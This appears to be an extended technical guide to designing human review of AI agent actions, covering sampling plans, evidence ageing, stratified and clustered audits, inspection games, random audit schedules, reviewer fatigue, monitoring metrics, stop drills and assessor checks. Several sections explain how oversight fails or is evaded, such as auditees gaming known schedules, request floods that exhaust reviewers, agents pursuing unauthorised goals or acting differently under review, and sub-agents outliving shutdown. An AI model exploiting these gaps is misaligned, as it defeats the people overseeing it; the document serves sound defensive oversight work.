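Good results don't justify light checking after conditions change. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, inspectors return to full inspection if production has stopped for more than three operating days, the units' configuration has changed, or conditions are no longer stable. For agents, a new model version, a new tool, wider permissions or rewritten standing instructions would count as a configuration change. So would a new version of the filter, since it changes which actions run without review.

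Each restart needs another 500 clean actions in a row. If the company updated every agent at once, full checking would slow all of them to 17% of their normal speed for about an hour and a half, even if the update was harmless. It can avoid this by giving the new version to 5% of its agents first. Those agents take 125 actions an hour, so reviewers can check every action and still sample 10% of the other agents' actions, with utilisation at 84%. If 0.1% of its actions were harmful, the new version would qualify for sampling after about five hours. A company that updates its agents every day would rarely finish this process, so it should group small changes together.

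After a suspension, *MIL-STD-1916* lets the government refuse further products until the producer has removed the causes of the defects. Sampling then restarts at the tightened stage.

### Evidence that expires

Even without an announced change, last month's checks are weaker evidence about today's agents than yesterday's are, because users bring new tasks and outside websites and data change. Deng's fraud study accounts for the age of checks. In it, a model scores each payment or application for fraud risk. Software may automatically approve or block cases in a score range only if the statistical upper limit on errors in random audits, plus an allowance for the audits' age, stays within a set risk limit. Everything else goes to a person.

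If the risk could rise by at most L per day, and audits have a mean age g, the allowance is L × g. The zero-findings bound at 95% confidence then becomes

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − (α − Lg))

where α is now the risk limit. For audits collected over W days whose results arrive after a delay D, the mean age is D + (W − 1)/2.

If the company in the example doesn't allow for the age of its evidence, it needs 12 working days of clean daily samples to support its limit of 0.05%. If it allows for a rise of 0.002 percentage points a day, it needs 17 days. If confirming each result also takes one day, it needs 19. With a two-day delay, it can never support the limit at this rate of review, because the evidence ages faster than new reviews can make up for it.

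The company can't determine L from its audit data. Deng proves that if the risk can change without restriction, two situations can produce identical past data even though every automated decision is right in one and wrong in the other. Someone therefore has to choose an allowance and justify it. In a simulated stress test where the risk was truly unsafe, the worst rate of wrong authorisation was 4% with the correct allowance, 61% with half of it and almost 100% with none.

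More auditing doesn't always mean more work for people. Deng tested the method on 334,125 online payments, with audit results arriving after three days:

| Audit rate | Total human review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% sampling rate, the audits gave too little evidence to automate as many decisions, so people had to make more of them. Above 10%, the audits took more time than the extra automation saved. On one day at the 10% rate, the software approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments. People decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the automatic approvals, for a total of 798 reviews, or 24.4% of the payments.

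The same trade-off applies to an agent filter, because randomly checking the actions it lets run takes reviewers' time away from escalated actions. The best rate won't necessarily be 10%. In Deng's two other main datasets, which covered card payments and cryptocurrency transactions, human review was lowest at a rate of 20% when audit results arrived immediately.

Delays in audit results made certification much harder. In the card data, with a 10% audit rate, the evidence was good enough to certify automation 25.4% of the time when results came immediately. This fell to 21.7% with a one-hour delay, 12.1% with three hours and 2.9% with seven. For agents, much of the delay comes from the second check, so a backlog of unconfirmed findings postpones when reviewers can safely hand work back to the software.

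Deng simulated both the audits and the delays on public data, without real reviewers, service times or a queue, so the percentages show how the method behaves but don't estimate what a fraud team would save. The review load also varied widely between periods. In the card data, an average of 46% of payments went to human review across the audit simulations, but in at least one period in 20, all of them did.

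## Sampling for harm that is rare, clustered or deliberate

The sampling plans so far assume that harmful actions occur independently of one another and that inspection doesn't affect how often they occur. Both assumptions are reasonable for telephone parts, but they can fail for agents because one bad document can mislead agents in many sessions and an attacker can adapt to the review scheme. Rare harm is a separate problem because a uniform sample of practical size finds almost none of it.

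### Sampling risky actions more heavily

If 20 actions in a lot of 20,000 are harmful, 532 random reviews will find about one harmful action every two days. That is enough to accept or reject lots, but it gives a poor estimate of how much harm they contain. *Stratified sampling* improves the estimate when the company has some idea where the harm is. The company divides the actions into groups (*strata*), for instance by the filter's risk scores, and takes a random sample from each, reviewing a larger share of the riskier groups.

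It then has to correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each finding by the inverse of its selection probability. If reviewers check one action in four, each finding stands for four harmful actions. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares ways of choosing test inputs for AI models, gives the standard estimate of the overall failure rate as

p̂ = Σ (N_h/N) × (s_h/n_h)

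where N_h is the number of actions in stratum h, n_h the number checked and s_h the number found harmful.

Suppose that 5% of the actions hold 80% of the harm. Then 1,000 risky actions include 16 harmful ones, and the other 19,000 include four. The uncertainty in the estimated number of harmful actions comes from both strata, and each contributes approximately

N_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

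to the variance, where p_h is the harmful share in the stratum. If reviewers check 266 actions in each stratum, the contributions are 43 and 282. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 18 harmful actions. A uniform sample of the same size has a standard error of 27.

| How the 532 reviews are divided | Risky actions checked | Other actions checked | Harmful actions found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
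|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 27 | 505 | 0.5 | 27 |
| Equally | 266 | 266 | 4.3 | 18 |
| For the best precision | 166 | 366 | 2.7 | 17 |
| Almost all on risky actions | 512 | 20 | 8.2 | 62 |

A uniform sample would need about 1,160 reviews to match the precision of the equal split. The equal split also finds eight times as many harmful actions as the uniform sample, which the team can correct and learn from. But the most precise division puts two-thirds of the reviews in the low-risk stratum, because that stratum is so large that even a small error in its rate matters.

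With the equal split, each harmful action found in the high-risk stratum counts as 3.8 in the estimate, and each one found in the low-risk stratum counts as 71. On about 17 days in 18, reviewers find nothing in the low-risk stratum and the estimate averages 16. On the other day they find one harmful action there, and the estimate jumps to about 87 although the true number is still 20. Discarding that day as an outlier would make the long-run average too low, because the rare high estimates offset the usual low ones. Pooling ten days of samples reduces the standard error to about six, if the harm rate stays the same.

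Stratifying also weakens the guarantee from a clean sample. If reviewers check 266 actions in the low-risk stratum and find no harm, the 95% upper confidence limit is still about 213 harmful actions in that stratum. With a clean uniform sample of 532, the limit would be about 112 for the whole lot. The company should therefore decide whether it mainly wants to find harm, estimate it or prove an upper limit on it.

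The benefit also depends on how good the risk scores are. If they were worthless, so that the "risky" 5% held only 5% of the harm, the equal split would have a standard error of 37, worse than uniform sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a method that divides items into strata and samples the more suspicious items in each stratum more heavily. On images of handwritten digits, of which the classifier misread 1%, random sampling with 100 labels had nine times the mean squared error of their method. On a breast cancer dataset, weighting by suspicion alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but weighting and strata together did better. On another set of digits, adding strata made the estimate less precise. Their experiments assume that every label is correct, so an agent review team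 would also have to correct for its reviewers' errors, using a separate d for each stratum if d varies between strata.

Savings can also be modest when failures aren't rare. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) examined how many human ratings are needed alongside a language model's ratings. Dividing the items into two strata reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%, and only when the model predicted human ratings well in one stratum and badly in the other.

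### Why every stratum needs some random checks

The last row of the table shows the effect of checking very few of the actions that look safe. With 20 reviews in the low-risk stratum, each finding there would count as 950 harmful actions, and the estimate would be less than half as precise as one from a uniform sample. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses a measure of sampling error that grows without limit as the share of checks in a relevant region approaches zero. If that share is zero, more data doesn't help, because the estimate can never include findings from that region.

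*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of those. The experts' decisions show that 60% of the nominations were good, but the AI reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers, because nobody has judged the other 800. Agreement among the AI reviewers doesn't show how many they missed, since similar models tend to make the same mistakes. A random sample of 192 of those 800 papers would estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of all submissions that were acceptable but missed, however many AI reviewers there were. Similarly, a company that adds a second filter for agent actions still needs random checks of the actions that both filters let through.

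A simple safeguard is to draw a fixed part of the sample uniformly from the whole lot and the rest from wherever harm seems likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses such a mixture to estimate very low error rates in language models, and reports that their failures are concentrated in certain kinds of input. If half of the 532 reviews are drawn uniformly, no finding can have more than twice the weight it would have in an ordinary random sample of the same size.

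### Harm with a shared cause

Harmful actions often share a cause. The agents may run on the same model, follow the same badly written prompt or read the same document in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Harm then comes in clusters, and reviewing many actions from one cluster partly repeats the same check.

The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures how alike the actions in a cluster are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), which applies it to repeated test runs of AI agents, describes it as the proportion of total variance that is due to differences between groups. It is 0 if knowing about one action in a session says nothing about the others, and 1 if all of them are harmful or none are. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, give the resulting loss of information as the *design effect*

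D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items checked in each cluster. Dividing the number of reviews by D gives the *effective sample size*.

Suppose each session in the running example has 40 actions and ρ is 0.1. If reviewers check whole sessions, D is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so 532 reviews give only as much information as about 109 independent ones. They also cover only about 13 of the day's 500 sessions. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, calculate the risks of such plans with a beta-binomial model, in which the harmful share varies between clusters. Under that model, the 532-action plan would accept 36% of lots with 1% harm instead of 9.9%, and reject 7% of lots with 0.1% harm instead of 1.7%.

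Drawing the 532 actions individually from the whole lot avoids this problem, so the original risks hold for that lot even if the harm is clustered. But a reviewer often has to read much of the session to judge one action. If that takes two minutes per session, reviewing 532 actions from about 330 sessions would take 15.9 hours. A better method is to sample sessions first and then a few actions from each. The table shows what it takes to match 532 independent reviews.

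| Actions checked per session | Design effect | Sessions | Total reviews | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 293 | 586 | 15.2 h |
| 6 | 1.5 | 133 | 798 | 11.8 h |
| 10 | 1.9 | 101 | 1,010 | 12.7 h |
| 40 | 4.9 | 65 | 2,600 | 26.1 h |

The cheapest number per session is approximately

m = √[(time to read the session / time to check an action) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

which is 5.7 here. If sessions differ in length, the software should choose them with probability proportional to their number of actions and then take the same number from each. Every action then has an equal chance of selection, and the results need no weighting.

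The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for reading the session. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one tool call in eleven. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it just had to name the type of each action.

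A company has to estimate ρ from its own data, which is difficult when it finds few harmful actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 among sessions in the same code repository, but these concern how far agents departed from their plans and what their reports left out or distorted, so they suggest only that 0.1 isn't an absurd guess for harm. In vaccination surveys, Hund and colleagues found that none of the usual assumptions about how clustering varies with the overall rate fitted the data well. Checking few actions per session limits the damage from a wrong guess. If a company assumed ρ was 0.1 and it was really 0.3, the design effect would be 2.5 instead of 1.5 with six actions per session, but 12.7 instead of 4.9 with all 40.

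Because harm clusters, it is also worth checking related sessions after each finding, as inspectors follow up a rejected lot. The company should correct any extra harm this uncovers but leave it out of its estimate of the harm rate, because reviewers didn't select those actions at random.

Some causes of harm affect every session at once. If all agents run on one model, a month of clean samples covers thousands of actions but only one model. Those samples are good evidence about that month's work, but much weaker evidence about what the model will do when it first encounters a poisoned document or an unfamiliar task.

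### When inspection stops violations from paying

Harm can also be deliberate. An outside attacker may be steering the agent, a user may be misusing it, or the agent may be pursuing a goal nobody authorised. The amount of harm may then depend on how the company inspects. Economists and game theorists study this as an *inspection game*.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe the standard version. A violator gains g, and pays a penalty F if an inspector checks. If the chance of a check is y, violating is worth on average

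y(g − F) + (1 − y)g = g − yF

Complying is worth zero, so violation stops paying when y is greater than g/F. If reviewers recognise only a share d of the violations they see, the condition becomes

y > g/(dF)

With d at 75.8%, a random sample of 532 actions out of 20,000 deters violations only if the penalty is at least 50 times the gain. If the four reviewers spent the whole day on random checks, they would cover 17% of actions, and the penalty would have to be at least 7.6 times the gain. Even if people reviewed every action, the penalty would have to be at least 1.3 times the gain.

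These formulas apply to inspection after the event, when the violator has already gained something. At an approval gate, a reviewer who recognises the violation also prevents the gain, and the condition becomes y > g/[d(g + F)]. With no penalty, this simplifies to y > 1/d, which is impossible. Blocking an action prevents that particular harm, but if a failed attempt carries no penalty, it is always worthwhile for the violator to try again.

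Sampling risky actions more heavily conflicts with deterrence because other actions are then rarely checked. With the equal split from the earlier example, a risky action has a 26.6% chance of being checked, and the penalty needed for deterrence is five times the gain. For any other action, the chance is 1.4% and the penalty needed is 94 times the gain. To deter deliberate harm, the company should set review rates according to what a violation could gain, even where reviewers have never found one.

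Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this problem for authorities that check claims for benefits or credit, where the "agents" are the claimants. In one example, a person entitled to 1 unit of money can claim 2, and pays a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the claim. If the audit rate is y, the false claim is worth 2 − 4y on average and the honest one is worth 1, so lying is no longer more profitable once the rate reaches 25%. At exactly 25% the two are worth the same and everyone might still lie, so the authority should audit slightly more. In the worst case, its payoff is 0.25 at the threshold and almost 1.9 just above it. Doubling the penalty would halve the audit rate it needs.

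A limited budget makes the change even more abrupt. If the authority can audit at most 25% of claimants, there is an equilibrium in which everyone claims the higher amount, because there are then too many suspicious claims for the audits to deter anyone. Benefit claimants are unlikely to switch all at once, but many copies of one AI model might well respond to the same conditions in the same way.

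### Why the review rate should be fixed in advance

The inspectors in the standard game also respond to incentives. If a check costs k and catching a violation is worth r, checking is worthwhile only when the share of violators is above k/r. The equilibrium violation rate is therefore k/r regardless of the penalty, and a higher penalty only lets inspectors check less often. In the running example, k/r equals the break-even quality of 0.11%, so reviewers who followed their incentives would stop checking at the normal harm rate.

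Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated what happens when both sides copy whichever behaviour is currently more successful. When inspectors were very scarce, the size of the penalty made no difference. If violations started out rarer than k/r, inspection died out and violation became universal. The simulation is highly simplified, but it shows the danger of letting reviewers cut back on checks because they have recently found nothing.

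The remedy is to commit to a review rate beforehand. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. If the inspector commits to a random schedule with the right probabilities, the other side does best to comply while any inspections remain. With one inspection for four periods and a penalty equal to the reward, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 20%. If the inspection is still unused, the probability should rise to 25% in the second period and 33% in the third. Once the inspection has been used, nothing deters violations in the remaining periods.

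A daily quota of reviews has the same weakness, because no checks remain once reviewers have used it up. The software can avoid this by selecting each action for review independently, with the same probability. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls this kind of plan "memoryless", since the number of past inspections does not help predict when the next will come. The drawback is that the workload varies from day to day. At a rate of 2.66%, the daily number of reviews would average 532 but range from about 487 to 577 on 95% of days.

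### What a penalty could mean for an AI system

The inspection game clearly applies to people. A company can dismiss an employee who misuses an agent, suspend a customer's account or end a supplier's contract. Outside attackers are harder to deter because the company often can't identify them.

A fine means nothing to the AI system itself. The company can withdraw the system's permissions, shut it down or replace it, all of which limit further harm. These measures deter the system only if it takes them into account when it acts, and the company can't assume that it does.

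Penalties have a clearer meaning during training. Ishikawa and Fontanari point out that their equations don't require anyone to be rational, because they can also describe learning, where more rewarding behaviour becomes more common. Suppose a developer trains a model on the results of its work, and violations earn extra reward unless a reviewer catches them. Then g is the extra reward and F is the reduction for being caught. If reviewers catch too small a share of violations, training makes them more common even if the model has no concept of punishment. The developer can set F as high as it likes, but a large F would also teach the model to avoid harmless actions that reviewers often refuse by mistake.

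A model that no longer learns from its work doesn't respond to F. Review still finds and limits the harm the model does, but the company shouldn't count on deterrence when it chooses the review rate.

### Unpredictable schedules

*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports a randomised trial of inspections during Chile's annual September ban on selling Pacific hake, a threatened fish. The researchers worked with the fisheries authority to vary how inspectors visited street markets, and sent mystery shoppers to see whether vendors would still sell hake. Visits on a predictable schedule were ineffective, while unpredictable ones greatly reduced sales. Some vendors hid the fish, or put it on ice and claimed to have bought it before the ban. More frequent visits backfired, apparently because vendors learned the inspectors' routine faster.

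Unannounced inspections can be predictable too. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that American nursing homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached. Patient survival followed the same pattern.

According to Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, predictable inspections work better when effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones work better when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Review of agent actions mainly aims to prevent breakdowns, so the theory favours random checks.

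In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a regulated firm that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, with an auditor checking four. When the firm knew which rounds the auditor would check, it reported honestly in those and added five percentage points to the figure in the others. The auditor never detected this, even when it chose the four rounds at random, because the firm still knew which ones it had chosen. Auditing more often after a suspicious result didn't help either, because the audited rounds never looked suspicious.

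When the auditor kept the draw secret, it detected the false reports in all 30 runs. Detection took an average of 1.3 rounds when the firm exaggerated every time and 2.1 when it tried to guess the schedule. This suggests that a company can publish its review rate as long as it keeps the selection of actions secret. The result doesn't predict how real firms would behave, because the simulated firm followed fixed rules and had nothing to gain or lose. AI systems may also behave differently when they expect review, which is another reason to give no sign of which actions reviewers will check.

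People are bad at choosing randomly, so software should select the actions to review. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) gives the same advice for security screening, warning against leaving the choice to individual guards. It also notes that scheduling staff to do a task at random times leaves them idle for much of the day. Reviewers who inspect finished work avoid this problem because only the choice of actions has to be random, so they can keep regular hours.

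### Floods of routine requests

An attacker can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In Turan's simulation, one malicious action arrives after a stream of routine ones, and the reviewer starts to tire after 25 reviews. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action had a 40% chance of approval after 50 routine actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the chance stayed at zero until about 100 routine actions. By about 250, it had reached roughly 80%, the ceiling with both guards.

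Turan again assumed the fatigue curve. The simulation also sends the malicious action to the reviewer under both guards, whereas a real guard that escalates less will usually miss more harm. Still, escalating fewer routine actions plausibly delays the overload without preventing it.

At 250 escalations an hour, the four reviewers in the running example can absorb another 184 an hour before the queue grows without limit, and they may become less careful well before then. The company can cap the number of requests each agent or workflow may send in an hour, and pause any that exceeds its cap until someone has found out why. A surge in one workflow then can't take up the review time set aside for the others. Legitimate bursts of work will sometimes have to wait, so the caps should allow for each workflow's normal peaks.

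The team should also keep seeding test actions during surges, when a fall in d would matter most. If d drops whenever volume rises, the company should lower the caps.

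## A complete review scheme and the signs that it is failing

The company in the running example can now combine its approval gate, filter and sample into one scheme. Its agents take 20,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. It has four reviewers and a limit of ten undetected harmful actions a day.

| Group | Actions a day | Harmful | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, high-stakes actions | 200 (1%) | 4 | Wait for approval |
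| Other actions the filter flags | 1,000 (5%) | 12 | Wait for approval |
| Everything else | 18,800 (94%) | 4 | Run at once, and reviewers check a random sample |

The split of the harmful actions is an assumption. The filter flags half as many actions as the one considered earlier, but it misses more harmful ones. It misses four of the 16 harmful actions outside the irreversible group (25%).

Some actions should not reach the reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Code has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside server, which the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company can add its own rules of this kind so that a tired reviewer can't approve the worst actions by mistake.

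### How the reviewers spend the day

The approval gate receives 150 requests an hour. To leave time for breaks and keep waits short, the company plans for 80% utilisation, or 347 reviews an hour. That leaves 197 reviews an hour for sampling, enough to check 8.4% of the 2,350 actions in the third group.

Requests at the gate go first and wait about eight seconds on average. The sampled actions have already run, so their reviews can wait for a quiet moment. If nobody answers a request in time, the software refuses it.

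This plan leaves out the second checks. Reviewers would wrongly flag about 224 of the day's 1,576 sampled actions, and a five-minute second check of each would take almost 19 hours. The company needs either about three more people for this work or a smaller sample. If the four reviewers did the second checks themselves within the same 80%, they could sample only about 690 actions a day. The calculations below assume that other people do the second checks.

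### What gets through

All 16 harmful actions in the first two groups reach a reviewer. With d at 75.8%, reviewers approve 24.2% of them, or 3.9 a day. In the third group, reviewers see 8.4% of the four harmful actions and recognise 75.8% of those, so 4 × (1 − 0.084 × 0.758) = 3.7 a day go undetected. In total, the scheme misses 7.6 harmful actions a day, or 3.8 per 10,000 actions, compared with 10 per 10,000 without review. If d were 13.6%, as in Anthropic's trial, the rate would be 8.9 per 10,000, which is little better than no review.

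The company is within its limit at 7.6 harmful approvals a day, but about one of these is an irreversible, high-stakes action. The company should report high-stakes actions separately and consider having a second person read all 200 of them, which would take 1.8 hours a day. If the two readers' mistakes were independent, harmful approvals in this group would fall from about one a day to one every four days. Refusals of harmless actions would rise from 28 to 52 a day, since either reader could refuse. Harmful approvals would fall less if both readers tended to miss the same things.

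### Which number matters most

| Change to the scheme | Undetected harmful actions a day | Per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Two reviewers | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Eight reviewers | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Filter misses 10% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Filter misses 50% | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| d = 86% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| d = 63% | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| d = 50% | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| d = 13.6% | 17.8 | 8.9 |

Detection matters most, followed by the filter, and headcount matters far less than either. Once the gate has enough reviewers, each additional one only enlarges the sample and finds one more harmful action about every nine working days. Raising d by ten percentage points would prevent or find as many harmful actions as hiring 15 more reviewers.

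The scheme meets the limit of ten a day as long as d is at least 61%, just below 63%, the lower end of the interval estimated from the seeded test actions. With d at 75.8%, the scheme still meets the limit if the filter misses up to 46% of the harmful actions it judges, but independent tests have found far higher miss rates when users didn't say clearly what the agent was allowed to do.

Better detection can justify a lot of extra reading time. Suppose reviewers could raise their detection rate to 86% by spending twice as long on each action. They would have time to sample only about 190 actions a day, but the number of undetected harmful actions would still fall from 7.6 to 6.2. However, such a small sample would provide very little information about the actions nobody checked.

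Better software can also help with harm that builds up over several steps. Alongside their study of reviewers, Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that records which data each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 steps that broke the user's restrictions. When it was allowed to block actions, the success rate of attacks on one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. It also blocked actions when part of the record was missing. However, these were constructed test cases, and the monitor depends on someone having stated the restriction.

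### What a clean day's sample excludes

If the 1,576 sampled actions produce no confirmed findings, the company can say with 90% confidence that no more than about 0.19% of the actions in the third group were harmful, or 36 actions a day. That is nine times the expected four, so the sample can rule out a serious breakdown but can't show that the company is within its limit. If d were 13.6%, the same result would rule out only a harmful share above 1.1%, or about 200 actions a day.

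Reviewers find no harmful actions in the sample on 78% of normal days, and they find one about every four days on average. A sensible rule is to correct a single finding and check related sessions, and to treat two confirmed findings on the same day as an alarm. If harmful actions are independent, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 37 working days. If harm in the third group rose tenfold, there would be a 72% chance of an alarm on the first day.

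A long run of clean samples is also a reason to investigate. In the example, 20 clean days in a row would happen less than 1% of the time if nothing had changed. The agents may have improved, but the reviewers or second checkers may have stopped recognising harm, or the software may have stopped sampling properly.

### Measures to watch

The company can follow the scheme with seven measures. *Queue age* is how long the oldest unanswered request has been waiting.

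| Measure | Normal in the example | Warning pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue age | Usually seconds | Stays high after a burst has passed | Too many requests, or reviewers are avoiding the difficult ones |
| Approvals per hour at the gate | About 127 | Rises with the same staff | The filter is flagging more, or reviewers are reading less |
| Time per decision | Median of 33 seconds | Falls steadily, or whenever the queue is long | Reviewers are rushing, or have learned to recognise routine requests |
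| Refusal rate at the gate | 15% | Falls along with seeded detection | Reviewers have become reluctant to refuse |
| Seeded detection | About 76% | Three or fewer caught out of ten | Detection has collapsed |
| Confirmed findings in the sample | One every four days | Two in a day, or none for a month | More harm, or a fault in the checking |
| Timeouts | Almost none | Clusters at certain hours | Gaps in staffing, or a flood of requests |

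Daily averages can hide problems, so the team should break these figures down by hour, reviewer and workflow. A shift that is calm until four o'clock and overwhelmed afterwards may still have an acceptable daily average. A change in one person's review times also shows up much sooner than a change in their detection rate.

A rise in the refusal rate after a model update needs particularly careful interpretation. The agents may be proposing more harmful actions, or the new model may be phrasing harmless commands in unfamiliar ways. Checking some of the refusals a second time will tell the two apart.

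The measures also cover only actions that pass through the review software. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company should compare the changes recorded by its databases, payment systems and code servers with the actions in its review log. If the payment system shows 300 payments by agents but the log shows only 240, then 60 payments bypassed review.

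### Shorter reviews with steady approvals

Shorter reviews with steady approvals are the most worrying pattern, because they are easy to mistake for good news.

The approval rate is steady because it hardly depends on detection. With d at 75.8%, reviewers at the gate approve about 1,020 of the day's 1,200 requests. If d fell to 13.6% and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, they would approve about 1,030. Those ten extra approvals would all be harmful actions, but on a chart they would look like ordinary variation.

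Time per decision is more revealing because reviewers need time to read the evidence. Something similar may be happening in software development. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Shorter reviews can also have harmless causes, such as earned trust or a better screen.

The team can settle the question with seeded test actions. Five seeds a day will give ten results after two days. If d has fallen to 13.6%, reviewers will catch three or fewer of the ten 96% of the time, while a team at 75.8% would catch so few only about once in 300 sets of ten. Confirming a smaller decline, such as from 76% to 60%, would take more than a month of seeding at this rate on each side of the change. If review times fall sharply, the team should add seeds instead of waiting for results at the usual rate.

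The company can also ask reviewers what they have just approved. When Hossain and colleagues tested participants' comprehension of the requests, 57% of answers were correct with the short prompt and 82% with the best interface. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, suggests a more thorough test. Reviewers reconstruct a finished workflow, explaining what happened, what evidence the agents used and where somebody could have intervened, and the company records their accuracy, speed and confidence.

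If detection has fallen, the company can reduce the load, improve the evidence on the screen, or have a colleague re-check some approvals and discuss them with the reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

### Load limits and the power to stop agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the underlying problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. It sets a load limit past which the system must slow or pause agents or add reviewers, so the company can't just expect the same people to read faster.

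The planned load in the example is 87 reviews an hour per person, which may be too many to do carefully. The framework's suggested way to find the right limit is to compare what reviewers catch under their normal load with what unhurried reviewers catch. If unhurried reviewers catch 90% of the test cases and busy ones catch 76%, the limit is too high. If both catch 76%, a lower limit won't help much, and the company should look at the evidence and training it gives reviewers.

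Requests to the gate also need a limit. At 347 an hour, reviewers would reach their planned load and have no time for sampling. The company could start pausing low-priority agents at 250 an hour, which would leave time for about 97 sampled actions. During a short burst, reviewers can postpone the sample until later in the day, but they shouldn't cancel it, because the company most needs to know the effects of unreviewed actions during a surge.

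The software should apply this limit automatically. It won't catch every problem, so people also need the authority to stop agents. The example's agents take about 42 actions a minute. If a reviewer takes 15 minutes to find a manager, another 625 go ahead in that time. Mistakenly pausing one of 20 equal workflows for those 15 minutes delays only about 31 actions. Any reviewer should therefore be able to pause a workflow immediately, without asking permission or having to prove afterwards that the pause was necessary.

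The shift leader should be able to stop all the agents and withdraw their access to tools. Restarting can take longer. The person who approves the restart should have seen what caused the problem and shouldn't have targets that depend on the agents' output.

The stop command also has to work. If somebody shuts down an agent but not the sub-agents it started, they may keep running unsupervised. The Australian framework recommends that a shutdown pass automatically to every sub-agent, that agents expire after a set time, and that the platform cap how many can run at once. A company should practise shutdowns regularly and measure the time from the order to the last action. The drill should also test whether agents can stop without leaving their work half done.

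### What an outside assessor should ask to see

A policy document will show that a company intends to review its agents' actions. Certificates don't prove much more. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but that this standard checks whether management processes exist and not whether the staff understand the work. An assessor who wants to know whether review is effective should ask for:

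1. The written definition of harm and the limit on undetected harm, with every change to either and the name of whoever approved it.
2. Logs from the systems that agents can change, to compare with the review log and find actions that went around the gate.
3. Every seeded test action and its result, including those the company later discarded, with d worked out separately for each kind of harm and for busy and quiet hours.
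4. Individual review times, waits and timeouts by the hour, along with the load limit and a record of what happened each time the load passed it.
5. The filter's miss rate on cases that nobody used to build it, and the findings from random checks of actions it let run.
6. The sampling rule, the date the company adopted it, the code that selects the actions, and a list of selected actions that nobody reviewed.
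7. The second checker's notes on flagged actions, especially the ones the checker dismissed.
8. Incidents that came to light in other ways, such as customer complaints, and whether a reviewer had approved the action.
9. The results of the latest stop drill, and the dates of all changes to models, tools and permissions.

Customer-reported incidents are valuable because they don't depend on the reviewers' judgement. If a company reports no confirmed findings but its customers keep finding harm, its d is probably much lower than it thinks.

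The assessor should also run tests, starting by planting new seeded test actions. In the example, 50 of these would take less than half an hour of the reviewers' time and measure d to within about 12 percentage points. The assessor should write the seeds independently and choose when they appear, so that the company can't prepare for them. Re-reading approved actions is a less efficient way to begin because so few of them are harmful. An assessor would have to check about 600 approvals to have a 90% chance of finding one harmful action, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each.

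An assessor can learn things from interviews that aren't in the logs. In the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, staff have to explain their work without help from AI. An assessor could similarly pick a recent approval and ask the reviewer what the action changed, what would have made it unacceptable and how to stop the agent. If the reviewer has never used the stop button, or thinks only a manager may press it, the reviewer's authority to stop the agent is only formal.

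In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which creates the first US framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The law concerns AI systems in general, so assessors of an approval scheme will still have to decide what counts as adequate review.

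### What the law requires

The best-known rule on human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

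It doesn't apply to every agent, because whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. An agent that sorts job applications may be covered, while one that tidies a company's code may not be.

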